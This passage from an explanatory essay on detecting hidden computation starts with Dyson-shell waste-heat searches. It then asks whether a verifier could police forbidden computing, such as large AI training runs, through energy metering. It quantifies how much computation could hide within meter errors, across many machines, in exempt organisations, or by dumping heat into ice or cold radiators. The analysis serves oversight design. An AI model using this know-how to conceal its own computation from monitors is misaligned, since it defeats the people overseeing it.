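Zackrisson and colleagues also explain how the search went wrong. Suazo and colleagues had estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitably bright infrared galaxy almost directly behind them. They applied this rate only to the stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gave two or three cases. But a faint star may be in that group only because a galaxy behind it supplied the light. Applied to all five million stars, the same rate gives about 60 cases, which is another example of the base-rate problem. Zackrisson and colleagues consider that figure unrealistic too, because other steps in the search would have removed many of those cases.

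### What a null result excludes

Even if every candidate turns out to be a galaxy, the search rules out only shells it could have detected. Its initial models covered shells at 100 to 700 kelvin that captured at least 10% of the starlight. A civilization that captured 1% of a Sun-like star's light, about 200 billion times humanity's present energy use, would fall below that threshold.

The filters might also have removed real shells. Suazo and colleagues discarded stars whose brightness varied, to exclude young stars, but they acknowledge that this would also exclude swarms with very large parts. A shell around a star with a galaxy behind it would have looked like a blend of light from the star and the galaxy, so it might have been discarded too.

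Astronomers need to know what fraction of shells a search would detect before they can use a null result to limit how common shells are. If a search would detect half of all shells of a given kind and finds none among five million stars, fewer than about one star in 800,000 has such a shell, with 95% confidence. An earlier Hephaistos study of more than 100 million stars did not try to explain each infrared source, and its best limit was about one star in 100,000.

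WISE could miss colder shells altogether. A shell at a hundred times the Earth's distance from the Sun would be at 39 kelvin and give off almost nothing at 22 micrometres, WISE's longest wavelength. But if it were a centimetre thick, it would need more than twenty times the mass of all the Sun's planets. Wright estimates that a shell of that thickness at the Earth's distance would need about one Earth mass of material, and the colder shell would have 10,000 times the area.

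## Detection when most energy goes to computation

Hidden computers are easier to find while computing accounts for a small share of energy use, as it still does on Earth. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that world energy supply that year was more than 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts. Data centres used about 0.3% of that total.

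Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, while total energy supply grew by 1.7%. If both rates continued, data centres would use half of all energy in about 37 years. This is only an extrapolation, and the IEA expects them to use around 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a similar extrapolation in which computing would need more power than the whole biosphere in roughly a century.

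A verifier who wanted to oversee such an economy with physical measurements would need four things to be true:

1. Forbidden computations need a lot of energy.
2. The verifier can account for all the energy that the economy uses.
3. The verifier can tell computing from other uses of energy.
4. The verifier can tell forbidden computing from permitted computing.

### How much energy a forbidden computation needs

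As chips use less energy per operation, a fixed limit on operations becomes easier to exceed in secret. The energy used per AI task has fallen even faster, which the IEA estimates at tenfold or more a year recently. That figure reflects better software as well as better chips, and training may not improve as fast. But if the power needed for a forbidden task fell tenfold every year, it would drop from 10 megawatts today to 10 kilowatts in three years.

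The IEA also notes that newer uses of AI, such as generating video, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. A project that has to keep up with the most capable systems would therefore not get the full benefit of these savings.

Some computations that a society might want to forbid could be small from the start. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider programs that might be conscious or have interests of their own, and warn that someone could create, imprison or mistreat such minds inside a single computer without anyone outside noticing. Nobody knows how much power a digital mind would need, but a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

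### Accounting for 20 terawatts

Suppose a civilization uses 20 terawatts, about as much as humanity does now, and its energy balance has an error of 1%. That error is 200 gigawatts, more than three times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. At one picojoule per operation, 200 gigawatts could power 2 × 10²³ operations a second, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations, the old American reporting threshold, in 500 seconds. If each digital mind needed as much power as a human brain, 200 gigawatts could run ten billion.

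The 1% is an assumption, but not a pessimistic one. According to the Energy Institute's review, two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. For a civilization with similar losses, a 1% error in estimating them would alone be about 130 gigawatts.

If the relative error stays the same, the amount of computation that can escape notice grows with the economy. The larger cases below are extrapolations that assume today's energy per operation.

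| Energy use | 1% of it | Time to complete 10²⁶ operations with that 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts, about today's total | 200 gigawatts | 500 seconds |
| 1,200 terawatts, 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 12 terawatts | 8 seconds |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts | 0.03 billionths of a second |

Waste heat limits how far down this table a civilization can get without leaving its planet. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet may become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. At that growth rate, humanity would reach the second row in about 410 years.

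To rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations spread over a year, the verifier of the 20-terawatt civilization would have to detect 3.2 megawatts. That requires an energy balance accurate to 0.16 parts per million, about 60,000 times better than 1%. Measuring the planet's heat from space would not help, because the Earth also radiates about 120,000 terawatts absorbed from the Sun.

The physical upper limit on computing is far too high to be useful for detection. *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution* (2016) points out that the supply of usable sunlight limits how much computing a civilization can do on the Earth's surface with solar power. At the Landauer limit and room temperature, the maximum is about 4 × 10³⁷ erased bits a second. That would allow 400 million runs every second, each with 10²⁶ operations that erase a thousand bits per operation.

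A secret project that uses 1% of the world's energy is at the same disadvantage against its declared rivals however large the economy is. But a computation of fixed size gets easier to hide as the economy grows, because its share of total energy use halves each time that total doubles.

### When a large load is no longer a clue

Today, learning that a large load is a computer narrows a search considerably. A hidden computing site is always a computer, so the strength of this clue depends on what share of innocent loads are computers too. If 0.3% are, finding that a load is a computer multiplies the odds that it is the hidden site by about 330. If 80% are, it multiplies the odds by only 1.25, even if the verifier's instruments work as well as they do today.

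The verifier would still want to check the loads that their owners say are not computers. This is easiest when the energy makes something that inspectors can count. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so the owner of a smelter that uses twice as much as its output requires would have to explain the excess. Heating is harder to check. A computer heats a room as well as an electric heater does, and Qarnot installs computers as radiators, so an accurate meter reading for heating does not rule out computing.

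### Telling permitted computing from forbidden

The verifier would therefore mostly be looking for forbidden computations among permitted ones. Researchers can often distinguish training from inference using power traces, at least on the few systems they have tested. But a trace doesn't show what a computation is for. An operator could use the same program to train one model to translate and another to design weapons, and the power traces might be almost identical.

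Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society with digital minds would need to govern what happens on any hardware that could house them, including privately owned computers. They suggest that, to protect privacy, a digital mind could do the inspections. It would have full access to the computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so everyone could check how it worked.

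Bostrom and Shulman also warn that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. An inspector that reads a computer's memory depends on the owner's hardware to show it the real contents, and outside sensors are meant to avoid that dependence. Still, if such inspectors could be made trustworthy, physical measurements would only be needed to find computers that had no inspector, not to determine what each computer was doing.

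### Metering every machine

The 200-gigawatt gap comes from using a single energy balance for the whole civilization. The civilization could instead meter every generator, machine and radiator and balance each one separately. Suppose half of its 20 terawatts goes to ten billion computers that draw one kilowatt each. A 1% error is then 10 watts per computer. To hide 3.2 megawatts within that error, an operator would have to spread the computation over about 320,000 computers, which would make it slower and less efficient.

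The meters' readings would also have to agree with one another, because the energy leaving the generators has to match the energy entering the machines, which has to match the heat leaving the radiators. An operator who falsified one meter would create a mismatch with the others.

More efficient chips would help the verifier as well. Re-running 1% of the declared work takes about 1% of the energy spent on that work, however efficient the chips become. Even 0.1% of the power used for computing would give the verifier 10 gigawatts for analysing readings, enough for about ten million H100s. But faster analysis cannot recover information that a meter never recorded, and a forbidden task of fixed size also takes less energy as chips improve.

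This works well against an operator with a few thousand machines, but less well against a government or company that owns a tenth of all the machines. At 10 watts per machine, such an owner could hide 10 gigawatts, enough for 10²⁶ operations in under three hours.

The demands on the meters would be severe:

- **Independent errors.** If every meter shared a fault that made it read 0.1% low, 20 gigawatts would disappear from the accounts. The meters should therefore come from several manufacturers, with separate calibration.
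- **Few false alarms.** With an alarm at three standard deviations, ten billion meters would produce about 13.5 million false alarms in every round of tests. Cutting that to about one would take a threshold of 6.4 standard deviations, which would let operators hide about twice as much on each machine.
- **Complete coverage.** A generator, computer and radiator that all lack meters would never cause a mismatch. Solar panels covering about eight hectares could supply 3.2 megawatts on average, so someone would still have to search the land from above. For a run of 10²⁴ operations over a year, the panels would fit on a large roof.

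Computer owners would have to accept meters that might expose their secrets and, unlike a utility looking for electricity thieves, would gain nothing from them. The metering rule would have to cover armies, intelligence agencies and the verifier, since any exempt organisation could hide a forbidden computation. Whoever collected the readings would know when every machine in the world was busy, and would also need to be monitored.

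Even perfect meters would leave a large gap, because they measure energy, not computation. The lowest bound Kimpson and colleagues calculated for a single A100 was 5.9% of its capacity. If that bound applied to all ten billion computers, and each were as fast as an H100, the hidden capacity would equal 590 million H100s, which could complete 10²⁶ operations in under three minutes.

### Computing in the cold

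A computer can also use less energy by running colder. At 3 kelvin the Landauer limit is a hundred times lower than at 300 kelvin, so the same energy can erase a hundred times as many bits. This hardly matters for present chips, but it would matter to a civilization whose computers came close to the limit.

The computer needs a cold radiator to achieve this gain. Refrigerating the chips is not enough, because moving one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to surroundings at 300 kelvin takes at least 99 joules of work, which brings the total back to what the warm computer would have used. Wright makes the same point about shells around stars, where the energy needed to erase a bit depends on the temperature of the shell's surface, not the sky behind it.

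A radiator at 3 kelvin is barely warmer than the cosmic background radiation left over from the early universe, which is at 2.7 kelvin. It loses about 1.5 millionths of a watt per square metre, so shedding one megawatt would take a radiator of about 680,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Texas. For each square metre of radiator, a computer at 3 kelvin erases about three million times fewer bits per second than one at 300 kelvin, even though erasing each bit takes less energy.

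Cold computers are hard to detect by their heat. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) calculates that a structure at 50 kelvin would glow at wavelengths near 50 micrometres, about five times as long as those Dyson proposed to search. Brian Koberlein's *cold compute farm* notes that very efficient computing is spread out and that its waste heat would be faint beside the star's light. Koberlein still expects that existing telescopes might just be able to detect a fully optimised halo of such computers from 100 light-years away.

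### Waiting for a colder universe

A patient civilization might not have to build a cold radiator, because the universe is cooling anyway. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) use this to suggest why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, is that advanced civilizations may have gathered resources and then gone dormant until computing takes less energy.

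As space expands, the temperature of the background radiation falls exponentially. In about 1.4 trillion years it will drop below a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by the accelerating expansion. That floor is about 10³⁰ times colder than today's background, so a joule saved until then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. Reversible computing can avoid many erasures, but Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization would still have to erase bits to correct errors.

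The practical gain would be much smaller. Computing produces heat, so a computer can stay that cold only by working extremely slowly. At 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. The gain over computing at 3 kelvin is then about 300 million-fold. At 10⁻⁸ kelvin, a civilization of the same size would use about 10 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations.

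The hypothesis also assumes that some civilizations arose long before ours, spread widely, coordinated well enough that no faction starts early, and held their territory against others. At least some of them must choose to wait, and waiting must leave few visible traces. If these assumptions hold, a search for waste heat would miss them because they have not yet done most of their computing. Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking instead for signs that someone is preventing the loss of matter, such as clusters of galaxies more massive than standard cosmology predicts.

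Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the thermodynamic reason for waiting until the universe is colder to compute. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else. Today's universe is full of matter that is not in equilibrium and can absorb that entropy, whereas Sandberg and colleagues assume that it has to go into the background radiation. A civilization with a hot body and a cold one can run an engine between them, use the work to erase bits, and put the entropy into the cold body. The number of bits it can erase before the two temperatures meet depends on the bodies' initial state, not on the temperature of the sky.

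Waiting does pay once everything within reach has come to the same temperature. If a body with constant heat capacity *C* is at temperature *T*_R and the background is at *T*, the body can pay for

*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × (*T*_R/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*_R/*T*))

erasures. A civilization that waits until the background is a hundred times colder than the body, instead of ten times, can erase about 14 times as many bits. But Bennett and colleagues argue that it could first enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use that as another place to put entropy. It would have no reason to wait until it had taken control of all accessible matter and used it up. On their account, the cooling sky gives a civilization an extra reason to expand now, which should make it easier to see.

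Their objection removes the main motive for aestivation, though a civilization might still delay computing for other reasons. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model, like the one they criticise, leaves out complications such as the falling density of the background radiation.

The objection also matters for detection on Earth, because a computer that can put its entropy into a nearby store, such as melting ice, need not release heat to the outside while the store lasts. A run of 10²⁶ operations at 0 °C would melt less than a tonne of ice at the Landauer limit, with a thousand erasures per operation, and about 300,000 tonnes at one picojoule per operation.
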